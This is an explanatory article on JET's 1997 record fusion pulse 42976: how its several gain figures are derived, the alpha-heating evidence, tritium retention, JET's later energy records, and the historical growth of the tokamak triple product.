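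The team measured the fusion power by counting neutrons. At the peak the plasma gave off 5.7 × 10¹⁸ neutrons a second. Each reaction that produces a neutron releases 17.6 MeV, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, which gives a fusion power of 16.1 megawatts. The count was accurate to about 8 per cent, so the true figure could have been 1.3 megawatts higher or lower.

The pulse ended in two stages. About 1.2 seconds into the heating, the edge of the plasma began to kink. The steep fall in pressure at the edge drives a current that feeds the kink. The team had learned to delay this instability by letting the total current fall slowly, and the current was down to 3.95 million amperes by the time fusion power peaked. The kink increased the heat losses, but the fusion power kept rising for another fifth of a second. Then a giant ELM occurred, the density jumped and the electrons cooled.

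The heating switched off as soon as instruments detected the ELM, because the team had limited the whole 1997 campaign to 2.5 × 10²⁰ neutrons so that people could enter the vessel again about a year later. Pulse 42976 released 13.8 megajoules of fusion energy, which corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, or 2 per cent of the limit. Leaving the heating on would have gained little. When the team did that in deuterium, the plasma settled into repeated ELMs and a lower fusion rate.

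Fusion power stayed above 10 megawatts for 0.7 seconds, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and near 16 megawatts for about 0.15 seconds.

The pressure was too flat across the middle and too steep at the edge, so the edge became unstable when the plasma as a whole had reached only about four fifths of the pressure that Troyon's rule allows. TFTR's supershots had the opposite problem, with too much of the pressure at the centre.

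### What separated the best pulses from the rest

JET ran eight high-power pulses of this kind in 1997. The figures below, from Keilhacker and colleagues, are the highest values in each pulse. Heating includes the small contribution from the plasma current, and the tritium share is the fraction of deuterium and tritium nuclei that are tritium.

| Pulse | Current (million amperes) | Heating (MW) | Tritium share | Stored energy (MJ) | Fusion power (MW) | Gain |
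|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42665 | 3.70 | 21.3 | 26% | 12.3 | 8.7 | 0.40 |
| 42675 | 3.65 | 23.2 | 52% | 13.2 | 10.0 | 0.43 |
| 42676 | 3.64 | 22.6 | 54% | 15.3 | 12.9 | 0.57 |
| 42677 | 3.62 | 21.6 | 49% | 13.4 | 12.3 | 0.57 |
| 42968 | 3.99 | 25.1 | 62% | 15.8 | 12.4 | 0.51 |
| 42974 | 3.98 | 25.6 | 67% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 0.64 |
| 42976 | 3.95 | 25.7 | 59% | 17.0 | 16.1 | 0.62 |
| 42979 | 4.03 | 23.8 | 63% | 13.4 | 10.7 | 0.45 |

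Some of the weaker results have simple explanations. The team ran pulse 42665 before it had loaded the walls with tritium, and only a quarter of the fuel was tritium. A sawtooth, a sudden collapse of the central temperature, limited pulse 42675. The heating switched off early in pulse 42979. Pulse 42968 had nearly as much heating as the record pulse, but some of it came from radio waves tuned to tritium, which turned out to heat only the electrons.

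Among the pulses that went well, fusion power depended mostly on stored energy, rising roughly as its square. The September record, pulse 42676, already had a good fuel mixture. It stored 15.3 megajoules and produced 12.9 megawatts. Scaling to the 17.0 megajoules stored in October multiplies the power by (17.0/15.3)², or 1.23, which gives 15.9 megawatts, almost exactly what JET produced that month.

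The plasma stored more energy because the team had raised the current and the field and had more beam power available. The current peaked at 3.8 million amperes in the September pulses and 4.2 million in October. The higher current improved confinement and raised the pressure limit. More heating alone would have done less. Keilhacker and colleagues found that the gain, corrected for the energy still building up in the plasma, fell slightly as the heating power rose.

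The record was repeatable, at least that day, since pulse 42974 had produced 15.8 megawatts about an hour earlier (Keilhacker, 1999, *JET Deuterium-Tritium Results and their Implications*).

### Why the same record has several gains

The simplest gain divides the fusion power by all the heating power that enters the vessel:

16.1 / 25.7 = 0.62 (more precisely, 0.626)

Keilhacker and colleagues report a ratio of fusion power to heating power of 0.62. The error is 8 per cent in the fusion power and about 10 per cent in the heating power, so the ratio is uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

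The figure of 0.64 has two possible origins. It is the highest gain reached in pulse 42974, at a moment when the heating had dipped slightly below its maximum of 25.6 megawatts. It is also 16 divided by 25, the calculation used in Physics World's *Fusion energy record smashed by Joint European Torus facility*. That article also attributes 22 megajoules of fusion energy to the 16-megawatt pulse, but JET produced that energy in a different, longer pulse at about 4 megawatts.

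Nuclear Engineering International (1998) and ITER's *The DT shots heard around the world* (2024) give the ratio of fusion power to heating power as 0.65, which is probably 0.64 rounded again. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Milestones* wrongly gives it as "65 per cent of the heating energy", but the ratio applies to power at the peak. Over the whole pulse, heating delivered about 36 megajoules in about 1.4 seconds, and fusion released 13.8 megajoules, less than 40 per cent of the heating energy.

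None of the eight pulses had a gain of 0.67. The only 0.67 in the JET team's table is the tritium share of pulse 42974. The gain of 0.67 most likely comes from dividing 16 megawatts of fusion power by 24 megawatts of heating power, which is less than either of the two best pulses received. The measurement error is larger than the differences between 0.62, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.67, so the choice among them makes no physical difference.

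The value of 0.95 is a different quantity, calculated for a moment about 0.3 seconds before the peak, when the fusion power was 14.2 megawatts and the plain gain was 0.55. At that moment 25.7 megawatts entered from outside and the alpha particles added 1.6. About 10 megawatts of this total went into raising the stored energy, 16.2 left the plasma, and most of the remaining megawatt was in beam atoms that passed through the plasma and hit the far wall.

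Keilhacker and colleagues divide the fusion power F by the plasma's losses L minus the alpha heating A:

F / (L − A) = 14.2 / (16.2 − 1.6) = 0.97

Their own result, from unrounded data, is 0.95. In a steady plasma, outside heating only has to replace the losses that alpha heating doesn't cover, so it equals L − A and this formula gives the ordinary gain. In this pulse, the formula leaves out the roughly 10 megawatts that were still raising the plasma's stored energy.

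Subtracting one large number from another magnifies the errors in both, and the team gives an uncertainty of 0.17. The true value could therefore have been anywhere from 0.78 to 1.12, so the measurement does not show whether this corrected gain was above or below 1.

The correction also assumes that cutting the heating would not reduce the fusion power from beam reactions. Reactions involving fast beam nuclei produced nearly 40 per cent of the fusion power. To hold the plasma steady, the operators would have had to cut the heating by about 10 megawatts, which would have left fewer fast nuclei and reduced the power from these reactions. The method that the JET Team used in 1991 allows for this by dividing the fusion power from beam reactions by the full beam power, and it gives pulse 42976 a gain of between 0.8 and 0.9. Keilhacker and colleagues prefer their newer formula because the older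 one ignores the time alpha particles take to give up their energy, the fast nuclei that radio heating produces, and a small loss through the plasma's rotation.

The older method allows the record to be compared with JET's best deuterium plasma of 1991, for which the same kind of calculation gave an equivalent gain of 1.14. With tritium in 1997, JET produced more fusion power than the 11 megawatts calculated for the 1991 plasma, but it needed 25.7 megawatts of heating instead of 15. The energy confinement time was also shorter, at about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. JET therefore never demonstrated the breakeven that its deuterium results had suggested, even after the correction for stored energy.

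The corrected gain stayed near its highest value for 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, about half an energy confinement time, before the kink at the edge increased the losses. A plasma has to last several confinement times before it can be considered settled. So 0.95 is good evidence of how well the plasma was insulated and how readily it fused at one moment, but weak evidence that JET could have sustained those conditions. Keilhacker and colleagues concluded that a modest improvement would be enough to bring the gain to 1 if the instabilities could be overcome, but that plasmas this short-lived would need a significant one.

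### How much the alpha particles contributed

The alpha particles carried one fifth of JET's 16.1 megawatts of fusion power, or 3.2 megawatts. External heating supplied another 25.7 megawatts, so the alphas provided 11 per cent of the 28.9-megawatt total. The formula Q/(Q + 5) gives the same result with a gain Q of 0.62.

An alpha particle in JET took up to about a second to slow down, so while the fusion power was rising, the plasma received this power with a lag. At 0.3 seconds before the giant ELM, the alphas were delivering 1.6 of the 2.8 megawatts they carried, and just before it they were delivering about 2.5 megawatts. The share that reached the plasma was therefore about 7 per cent at the earlier moment and 10 per cent at the peak.

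Keilhacker and colleagues also quote a share of about 16 per cent, which they get by dividing the alpha power by the heat the plasma was losing. The plasma was losing much less heat than it was receiving. This share is a reasonable measure of how near the plasma was to ignition, where the alphas must replace all the heat lost.

The ratio of fusion power to absorbed power was higher at the centre than in the plasma as a whole. Fusion there released 0.63 megawatts per cubic metre, slightly more than the 0.59 the plasma absorbed from outside. This held out to 35 per cent of the distance to the edge, a region that contains about an eighth of the plasma's volume. Most of the alpha heating went to the electrons, which received little heat from the beams. At the centre, it was as large as any other source of electron heating. The team could therefore expect to detect a rise in electron temperature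 from the alphas, and did so in a separate series of pulses.

### The electricity that JET drew

The gain of 0.62 leaves out nearly all the electricity that JET used. EUROfusion's *How much power is needed to start the reactor* gives JET's consumption as 700 to 800 megawatts when it ran. Power Technology's *EFDA JET Fusion Flywheel Energy Storage System* gives a similar total, with over 300 megawatts from the grid and up to 400 from flywheels that stored energy on site. Dividing the 16.1 megawatts of fusion power by JET's total consumption gives a wall-plug gain of about 0.02 at the peak.

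The ratio for the whole pulse is lower still. *The JET Magnet Power Supplies and Plasma Control Systems* (Bertolini, Mondino and Noll, 1987) gives the electrical energy for one pulse as 10,000 megajoules. Pulse 42976 released 13.8 megajoules of fusion energy, about 0.14 per cent of that. The 1987 figure is a general one, not a measurement of this pulse, but the ratio would stay below 1 per cent even if the figure were several times too high. The magnets have to run for many seconds while the operators build up the plasma and shut it down, and fusion was strong for only about one second.

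These ratios reflect JET's magnets more than its plasma. Its copper coils turned a lot of electricity into heat. Even if the heating systems had wasted half of the electricity they used, they would have drawn only about 50 megawatts, so the coils must have taken most of the rest. Superconducting coils carry a steady current without resistance, and EUROfusion expects a future plant to draw 200 to 300 megawatts and produce 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts of electricity. JET was not designed to save power and had no equipment for turning fusion heat into electricity.

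A fairer test of JET's plasma assumes magnets that use no power. By the formula of Wurzel and Hsu, a plant with a gain of 0.62 would get back 0.45 units of electricity for each unit it used for heating, even before counting the power for pumps and cooling.

A practical plant needs a gain of about 20, some thirty times JET's, but the plasma conditions need to improve by a smaller factor because gain climbs steeply as a plasma approaches ignition. Pulse 42976 reached a triple product of 8.7 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ keV s, and Navratil's realistic requirement for a gain of 10 is about three and a half times that.

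Duration was a more serious problem. JET's best plasma lasted about a second in a state that was bound to end in an instability. The plasmas the team could keep steady for several seconds, with regular ELMs, had a gain of only about 0.2. A power plant would have to combine the insulation of the short-lived plasma with the stability of the steady one, at a much higher gain than either.

JET also produced far less power and burned far less fuel than a power plant would. A plant that sends out 1,000 megawatts of electricity at 40 per cent efficiency needs about 2,500 megawatts of heat, more than 150 times the fusion power of JET's record. If nearly all of that heat came from fusion, the plant would burn almost 400 grams of tritium a day. Pulse 42976 burned about 25 millionths of a gram, and Nuclear Engineering International put the whole campaign's total at about a milligram. A plant would also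 have to breed its tritium in a lithium blanket, which JET did not have.

### Whether the record still stands

As of November 2026, no magnetic machine is known to have exceeded JET's 1997 fusion power of 16.1 megawatts or its gain that year. Wurzel and Hsu confirmed in August 2025 that the gain was the highest of any tokamak. ITER wrote in 2024 that the power record still held.

Keilhacker had expected JET itself to go further. His 1999 paper reported calculations for plasmas with an internal transport barrier, similar to those of JT-60U, at a field of 4 teslas. They predicted about 30 megawatts of fusion power and a gain of at least 1 with JET's existing heating. The best such plasma in 1997 had produced 8.2 megawatts. Its tritium share was only about 30 per cent, which left room for improvement, but reaching the predicted power required nearly a fourfold increase.

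JET did not reach breakeven. When it returned to D-T fuel in 2021 and 2023, the team aimed for long pulses and broke JET's records for fusion energy, with gains of 0.33 and 0.37. According to EUROfusion, fusion power in the 2021 record pulse averaged around 11 megawatts over five seconds, below the brief peak of 1997.

Lasers have achieved higher gain, with the National Ignition Facility reaching 4.13 in April 2025, measured against the laser energy that hits the target. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) reports that it was still the only machine to have passed breakeven as of August 2026. Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that is building a tokamak called SPARC and hopes it will be next. Wurzel and Hsu give SPARC's stated goal as a fuel gain of 2, and ITER's goal is to produce 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts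 of heating.

*Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the American company Fuse announced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot, the most by any commercial fusion company. JET's record pulse produced nearly four million times as many. At Culham, where JET stood, engineers are adding beams to a smaller tokamak, MAST Upgrade. The beams should double its plasma temperature to 60 million degrees, according to World Nuclear News' *Heat raised for UK's MAST Upgrade fusion machine* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the temperature of the nuclei in pulse 42976.

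## What else the 1997 campaign tested, and JET's later energy records

Pulse 42976 released about 2 per cent of the 675 megajoules of fusion energy that JET produced in 1997. Most of the rest came from experiments to find out how a D-T plasma behaves when it lasts for several seconds, whether deuterium pulses had predicted D-T results correctly, whether alpha particles heat the plasma, and how much tritium would stay in the machine.

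### A steadier plasma

Pulse 42982 released the most energy of any in 1997, 21.7 megajoules, by holding about 4 megawatts of fusion power for about 4 seconds. The record-power pulse reached about 16 megawatts but released 13.8 megajoules. In pulse 42982, the operators drove 3.8 million amperes through an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium and heated it with 21.5 megawatts of beams and 2.3 megawatts of radio waves. Keilhacker gives the plain ratio of fusion power to heating power as 0.18 over 3.5 seconds.

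This time the team allowed regular ELMs, which prevented a giant one but also released heat. The 3.5 seconds covered about eight energy confinement times of about 0.44 seconds each, half that of pulse 42976. With 23.8 megawatts of heating, the plasma therefore held about 10 megajoules instead of 17. Fusion power rises roughly as the square of the stored energy, which explains most of the drop from 16 megawatts to 4.

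The gain of 0.18 is still a better guide to a reactor than the 0.62 of pulse 42976. It needs no correction for rising stored energy, because the heating only replaced losses. After eight confinement times, less than a thousandth of a plasma's original heat remains, so the plasma's condition no longer depends on how the operators built it up. No instability ended the pulse. Maggi, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of T and D–T results in JET with ITER-like wall*, attribute its length to how long the heating systems could run at full power and to the limit on neutrons.

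Even this plasma was some way from reactor conditions. About 30 per cent of its neutrons came from reactions between nuclei of the hot plasma, and the rest came from reactions involving fast nuclei from the heating systems. Its pressure, relative to what its current and field could hold, was about 60 per cent of the value assumed for ITER, because JET lacked the heating power to raise it. In other D-T pulses the team lowered the field to 2 teslas, which reduced the heating needed, and reached the ITER value.

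### Predictions from deuterium, tested with tritium

Equivalent gains assume that tritium would not change the plasma. To test this, the JET team calculated how fast heat and particles had leaked from a deuterium pulse, then simulated the same plasma with D-T fuel, assuming the same leakage and adding the alpha heating. Finally, they ran the pulse with D-T fuel and compared the results. Keilhacker and colleagues report two such comparisons.

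| | Heating assumed (MW) | Fusion power calculated (MW) | Heating in the D-T pulse (MW) | Fusion power measured (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams only | 19.1 | 9.2 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| Beams and radio waves | 22.0 | 12.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 |

The second pair agrees within the 8 per cent uncertainty of the neutron count. In the first pair the measured power was a third higher than the calculated power, but the D-T pulse received 12 per cent more heating. In a plasma that is still warming up, the stored energy rises roughly in proportion to the heating, so the fusion power should rise roughly as the square of the heating. Multiplying the calculated 9.2 megawatts by the square of 21.3/19.1 gives 11.4 megawatts, which is within 8 per cent of the measured power.

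The team also compared deuterium and D-T pulses with the same stored energy. The D-T pulses produced about 210 times as much fusion power, with a scatter of 10 per cent. This matched the ratio assumed in the calculations, so the conversion from deuterium to D-T was sound, at least for H-mode plasmas without ELMs. But a team may still fail to reproduce its best deuterium plasma with tritium, as the 1991 pulses had shown.

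TFTR had needed much more heating to form an internal transport barrier with D-T fuel than with deuterium. This cast doubt on JT-60U's highest equivalent gains, which came from plasmas with such a barrier. JET formed barriers in D-T with about the same heating power as in deuterium. The current settled into a different pattern at first, and the operators had to change the starting gas, the rate at which they raised the current and the early heating. JET's result weakens the objection to the JT-60U gains, but it does not show that JT-60U would have reached a gain of 1.

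All these predictions were for a different fuel in the same machine, with nearly all the same settings. Predicting the confinement time of a larger machine requires much more extrapolation, and the Alcator-INTOR law had failed at it.

### The search for alpha heating

Even in JET's record pulse, the alphas supplied only about a tenth of the heating, so their effect was hard to distinguish from others. Hotter electrons in a D-T plasma could also result from the fuel's greater mass, since TFTR's plasmas had confined heat better with tritium, the heavier isotope.

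The team separated the two effects by varying the fuel. They ran a series of pulses with about 10.4 megawatts of beam power and raised the tritium share from zero to 92 per cent, loading the walls and the gas with the same mixture as the beams. An effect of mass should grow steadily with the tritium share, while alpha heating should peak near an equal mixture and almost vanish at both ends, where one fuel is scarce or absent. To limit other heating of the electrons, the team left out radio heating and kept the density low.

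The electrons were hottest in the pulse with 60 per cent tritium, which produced 6.7 megawatts of fusion power. Their central temperature reached 12.3 keV, compared with 10.5 keV at 92 per cent tritium. A statistical fit to the whole series, adjusted for small differences in beam power, gave a temperature rise of 1.3 ± 0.23 keV for 1.3 megawatts of alpha heating. The pulses with almost pure deuterium and almost pure tritium had the same confinement time, 1.2 seconds. The team had also heated deuterium plasmas with radio waves as a stand-in for alphas, and each megawatt raised the temperature by the same amount as a megawatt of alpha heating. Keilhacker and colleagues called the evidence for alpha heating unambiguous.

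Budny (2016) disputed that in *Alpha heating and isotopic mass effects in JET plasmas with sawteeth*, which re-examined the same pulses. He argued that the one with 92 per cent tritium was a poor comparison. It ran at least four weeks after the others, its walls released about 50 per cent more gas, and its edge was denser and contained more carbon, all of which could have kept it cool. The next most tritium-rich pulse had some of the hottest electrons in the series, with only about half the alpha heating of the best mixture.

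Budny also pointed to the sawteeth, which cut short the rise in temperature. The first large one came after about 0.9 seconds in pure deuterium and 1.6 seconds in the tritium-rich plasmas, so heavier plasmas had longer to warm up. A simulation with no alpha heating, in which heavier fuel made the nuclei hotter, roughly reproduced the measured electron temperatures. Budny and Subba (2018), in *Alpha heating, isotopic mass, and fast ion effects in deuterium–tritium experiments*, concluded that the data from both TFTR and JET were consistent with both the expected alpha heating and no alpha heating.

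The alphas may still have heated the plasma. The argument for excluding the effect of mass relied heavily on one pulse, and without that pulse the 1997 series cannot separate alpha heating from the effect of mass. Maggi and colleagues, writing for JET's later team, call the 1997 results "somewhat ambiguous".

The team tried again in 2021 with a test based on timing. Beams mostly heat the nuclei, and alpha particles take several tenths of a second or more to slow down, so alpha heating should continue after the beams stop. The operators switched off the beams in one D-T pulse that had reached about 12 megawatts of fusion power. The neutron rate fell, but the central electron temperature rose and then stayed at about 10 keV for 130 milliseconds. In a matching deuterium pulse, the temperature fell at once.

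In a second experiment the operators varied the radio heating of the deuterium nuclei in a regular cycle, which varied the fusion rate and therefore the alpha heating. The electron temperature followed the ion temperature with a lag of about a ninth of a cycle, which *Detection of alpha heating in JET-ILW DT plasmas* (2024) attributes to the time the alphas need to pass on their energy. Together the two experiments are much stronger evidence of alpha heating than the 1997 series, because neither relies on comparing plasmas of different mass at their hottest moment.

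### Tritium in the walls

JET had only 20 grams of tritium on site in 1997, but its processing plant cleaned and reused the supply eight times, so the machine received 99.3 grams in all. Most of this went to the beam system, which returned more than 98 per cent of it. The operators fed the other 35 grams into the vessel as gas, and about 30 per cent of that, some 10 grams, stayed there. After two months of running on deuterium and ordinary hydrogen to flush it out, 6 grams remained, more than three times what the team had expected based on the 1991 experiment.

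The problem did not show up in the plasma. Its tritium content fell to about 0.1 per cent, as predicted, because the plasma could not reach the missing tritium. The plasma had worn carbon off the tiles, and the carbon had settled again as films that trapped all isotopes of hydrogen, including tritium. The thickest films formed on water-cooled parts of the divertor, at about 50 °C, in places the plasma did not touch. Some of these films later flaked off and fell to the bottom of the divertor. In 1991 JET had no divertor, and the whole vessel was at about 300 °C, too hot for such films to hold as much hydrogen.

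Six grams is a small amount in an experiment, but a power plant that burns almost 400 grams a day has to feed in more. If it trapped even 1 per cent of 400 grams each day, it would accumulate about 1.5 kilograms a year, radioactive and lost as fuel. Keilhacker concluded that retention at JET's rate would be unacceptable in ITER.

Between 2009 and 2011 engineers replaced JET's carbon tiles with beryllium in the main chamber and tungsten in the divertor, the materials then planned for ITER. Mailloux, the head of JET science, reports in *JET research for the preparation of fusion power plants* (2024) that experiments up to 2016 confirmed that the new wall retained little fuel. Mailloux also reports that until 2014 the team struggled to match the confinement it had achieved with carbon, and that the operators had to learn to flush tungsten out of the plasma, partly by firing frozen pellets to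 trigger frequent small ELMs.

### The energy records of 2021 and 2023

JET ran on D-T fuel again from August to December 2021 and from August to October 2023. The 2021 experiments and the accompanying pure-tritium ones used about a kilogram of tritium, ten times as much as in 1997. The beams could deliver up to 30 megawatts, and the limit on neutrons was six times higher. The main goal for fusion power was at least 10 megawatts for 5 seconds.

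The table compares the best pulses. Gain is the fusion power or energy divided by the heating supplied. The gain for pulse 42976 is a momentary peak, while the others are for sustained operation.

| Pulse | Tritium share | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42976 (1997) | 59% | 13.8 | 0.62 |
| 42982 (1997) | 50% | 21.7 | 0.18 |
| 99950 (2021) | 50% | 45.8 | 0.25 |
| 99971 (2021) | 85% | 59 | 0.33 |
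| 104522 (2023) | Mostly tritium | 69 | 0.37 |

Maggi and colleagues report that pulse 99971 produced 10.1 megawatts for 5 seconds, slightly less than the average that EUROfusion gives. The result depended on an unusual fuel mixture, in which all the beams fired deuterium into a plasma that was 85 per cent tritium. The deuterium was accelerated through 100,000 to 120,000 volts, which brought it close to the best energy for fusion, and radio waves accelerated more of the deuterium. JET had tried this use of radio waves in 1997, when 6 megawatts of radio power in a plasma of 91 per cent tritium gave 1.7 megawatts of fusion power.

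For the same stored energy, these plasmas produced about 50 per cent more fusion power than those with equal parts of deuterium and tritium, as the team had predicted. But the method would not work in a power plant, where alpha particles must do most of the heating and fast beam nuclei contribute little. The fairest measure of progress since 1997 is therefore the sustained gain of the equal mixture, which rose from 0.18 to 0.25.

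After 1997 the JET team worked mainly on sustaining fusion power for longer, since energy is power multiplied by time. Wurzel and Hsu note that the later campaigns did not aim at records for gain or triple product. JET's copper coils and its wall heat up during a pulse and cool only between pulses, which limited full-power operation to about 5 seconds. A plasma that produces 12 megawatts for 5 seconds releases four times as much energy as one that peaks briefly at 16 megawatts and averages 10 megawatts over 1.5 seconds.

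The metal wall also made it harder to set a new power record. The 16 megawatts of 1997 came from a plasma without ELMs, but with the metal wall the operators often needed ELMs to remove tungsten. A higher plasma current would have improved confinement, but it makes ELMs less frequent, so the team ran its record energy pulses at 2.5 million amperes or less, compared with 4.2 million in pulse 42976. Five seconds was about 25 confinement times in these plasmas, so the confinement time was about 0.2 seconds. An attempt at 3.5 million amperes peaked at 8.3 megawatts before impurities and density rose out of control. Another tritium-rich pulse, 99972, reached 12.5 megawatts for 2 seconds, but impurities then gathered in its centre and its power fell.

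JET shut down in December 2023, forty years after its first plasma, which left no tokamak able to run on D-T fuel. Engineers are now dismantling it, a job planned to take a decade or more. Their early tasks include removing tiles to study what the plasma left in them.

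## How fast performance rose and why the records stopped

Between 1969 and 1995 the highest triple product in a tokamak rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled every 1.7 years on average, slightly faster than the rate at which computer chips improved. No tokamak is known to have beaten the 1995 value since. If the trend had continued, the record would have been nearly ten times higher by about 2001.

### Fifteen doublings in 26 years

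Wurzel and Hsu report a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ m⁻³ keV s for T-3 in 1969 and 7.9 × 10²⁰ for TFTR. They date the TFTR pulse to 1996 in their text but to 17 February 1995 in their data table, and the more specific date is probably right. The second value is 39,500 times the first, which is a little over 15 doublings in 26 years, or growth of about 50 per cent a year.

The average hides a steep early rise and a long slowdown. The figures below follow the record from one machine to the next.

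| Period | Machines | Growth in triple product | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | T-3 to Alcator A | 1,200-fold | 0.9 |
| 1978–1984 | Alcator A to Alcator C | 5-fold | 2.6 |
| 1984–1991 | Alcator C to JET | 5-fold | 3.0 |
| 1991–1995 | JET to TFTR | 1.3-fold | 9 |
| 1969–1995 | T-3 to TFTR | 39,500-fold | 1.7 |

Progress slowed less than these numbers suggest. Most of the early growth in the triple product came from raising the density of plasmas that stayed near 1 keV, far too cold for breakeven. JET's best deuterium plasma of 1991 had only five times the triple product of Alcator C's, but it was 12 times as hot and held its heat 15 times as long, at one thirty-seventh of the density.

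### Extending the curve to ITER

Wurzel and Hsu list a projected triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER, from a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. This is 9.4 times TFTR's record, or 3.2 more doublings. If the triple product had kept doubling every 1.7 years, a tokamak would have reached ITER's value five and a half years after TFTR's record, by about 2001. Wurzel and Hsu give 2039 as the planned date.

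The predicted date depends on which years of growth are extended. Extending the growth from 1969 to 1978 gives about 1985 for reaching ITER's value. Extending the slower growth from 1978 to 1995 gives about 2006, still 33 years too early.

The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the trend could continue only as long as its causes did. *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019) attributes the rise to better understanding of plasmas, better technology and larger machines, which hold their heat longer and cost more. By the 1990s size mattered most. ITER is supposed to run at less than half the temperature of TFTR's record plasma and one and a half times the density, so nearly all the improvement has to come from a confinement time 13 times as long. The longer confinement is supposed to come from ITER's size and a plasma current of up to 17 million amperes, about four times that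 of JET's record pulse.

TFTR and JET, which set the records of the 1990s, were both being designed by 1974. Their teams spent the next two decades building them, adding heating and learning to run them well. Further growth then required a much larger machine, and none has operated. The United States cancelled its planned successors to TFTR, and ITER is decades late. The best tokamak value since 1998 in Wurzel and Hsu's data is 2.2 × 10²⁰, which JET reached in 2021 and which is little more than a quarter of the record. Most tokamaks operating since 1998 were never meant to break the record. Wurzel notes that many important experiments have other goals, such as studying instabilities.

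A strong magnetic field can raise the triple product without a larger machine, as the small Alcators had shown. SPARC uses the same approach, with magnets made from newer superconductors. Its projected density of 4 × 10²⁰, temperature of 20 keV and confinement time of 0.77 seconds multiply to 6.2 × 10²¹, more than four fifths of ITER's value, in a much smaller machine. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. If SPARC succeeds, a forecast based on machine size will have been too pessimistic, unlike the one based on the curve, which was too optimistic.

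### The comparison with computer chips

Lister and Weisen (2005), in *What will we learn from ITER?*, plotted the triple product of tokamaks alongside the energy of particle accelerators and the density of chips, which follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They put the rise in the triple product at a million-fold in the thirty years up to JET's D-T experiments. FuseNet, a European network for fusion education, shows a similar chart but gives a 10,000-fold rise in thirty years. ITER's *Fusion Energy* gives the same rise over sixty years.

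These claims imply a doubling every 1.5, 2.3 and 4.5 years respectively, so whether fusion beat Moore's law depends on where the curve starts and ends. A million-fold rise to the 1990s level must start near 10¹⁵, which is about what ZETA reached in 1957 and a twentieth of T-3's value. A sixty-year period includes decades without a new record.

Brian Potter's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that comparing fusion with Moore's law is misleading even if the numbers are right. Chips were already a working product when Moore's law began to describe them. Potter thinks fusion should be compared with technologies that barely worked yet, which usually improve much faster. The doubling times below are calculated from his figures.

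| Technology | Start | End | Growth | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's light bulb, life | 14.5 hours, 1879 | Nearly 1,400 hours, 1880 | About 100-fold | 2 months |
| Marconi's radio, range | 30 feet, 1894 | 2,100 miles, 1901 | 370,000-fold | 4.5 months |
| Fission reactors, power | 0.5 watts, 1942 | 10 megawatts, 1954 | 20 million-fold | 6 months |
| Tokamaks, triple product | 2.0 × 10¹⁶, 1969 | 7.9 × 10²⁰, 1995 | 39,500-fold | 20 months |

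Fusion performance could double many times before a machine came close to being useful. T-3's triple product was about 23,500 times too low for breakeven at 15 keV. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, a tokamak would still have been 23 times short. Potter finds governments' continued funding of fusion more remarkable than its rapid improvement. He thinks private backers would have given up once it became clear that plasma was hard to confine.

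His examples overstate the contrast, however. All three technologies succeeded, and the growth curves of abandoned inventions are mostly forgotten. The fission figures also start from a much more advanced point, because the 1942 reactor already sustained a chain reaction, which engineers then scaled up. Lister and Weisen point out that the difficulty with fission is keeping the reaction slow enough. The equivalent starting point for magnetic fusion would be ignition, which no machine has reached.

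Potter himself gives a more favourable account of the slow progress. He argues that Marconi and Edison needed only a few years because other people had spent decades studying electricity, whereas fusion researchers had to build their machines and work out the behaviour of hot plasma at the same time, and each task kept delaying the other. The history of the experiments supports this. Spitzer designed a power plant before anyone knew that plasma would leak at something like Bohm's rate, and the physicists at ASDEX found H-mode without looking for it. This explains why progress was slow, but the comparison with chips still fails because chipmakers understood their materials much better.

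Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, accepts that the triple product grew about as fast as chip performance did, but notes that chip makers had something to sell at every stage, so each generation could help pay for the next. A tokamak with half the triple product it needs sells no electricity. Chips also improved by getting smaller, which made each transistor cheaper, while tokamaks improved largely by getting bigger. Lister and Weisen acknowledge that costs and staff grew along with performance, until only groups of countries could afford the next step. From then on, progress depended on a few government decisions, which could not be predicted from the earlier trend.

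### Two ways to calculate confinement time

The record value depends on how confinement time is defined. For pulse 42976, JET's team gives a triple product of 8.7 × 10²⁰, while Wurzel and Hsu's figures give 4.7 × 10²⁰, with the same temperature and density but a different confinement time.

The difference arises while a plasma is still warming up. Let W be the energy stored in the plasma, P the total heating power and G the rate at which the stored energy is growing. The teams at JET and JT-60 divide the stored energy by the power that is actually leaking out:

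τ = W / (P − G)

TFTR's team and Wurzel and Hsu divide by all the heating:

τ* = W / P

In a steady plasma G is zero and the two are equal. At the peak of pulse 42976, the plasma held 17 megajoules and received about 28 megawatts, including the alpha heating. About 10 of those 28 megawatts went into raising its stored energy. The JET method subtracts them and gives 17/18, or 0.94 seconds. Dividing by all 28 megawatts gives 0.61 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu also leave out the energy of the fast beam nuclei, which reduces W to 13.6 megajoules and the confinement time to about 0.5 seconds (0.51 in their table).

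JET's method shows how well the plasma is insulated, while Wurzel and Hsu's shows how near it is to breakeven in the ordinary sense, with all the heating counted. Both are valid, but each triple product should be paired with the gain calculated by the same method. JET's 8.7 × 10²⁰ goes with the corrected gain of 0.95, and Wurzel and Hsu's 4.7 × 10²⁰ with the plain gain of 0.62. Pairing JET's triple product with the plain gain makes it look as if the plasma should have performed better. Wurzel and Hsu chose their method so that a gain of 1 would mean the same thing for every magnetic machine.

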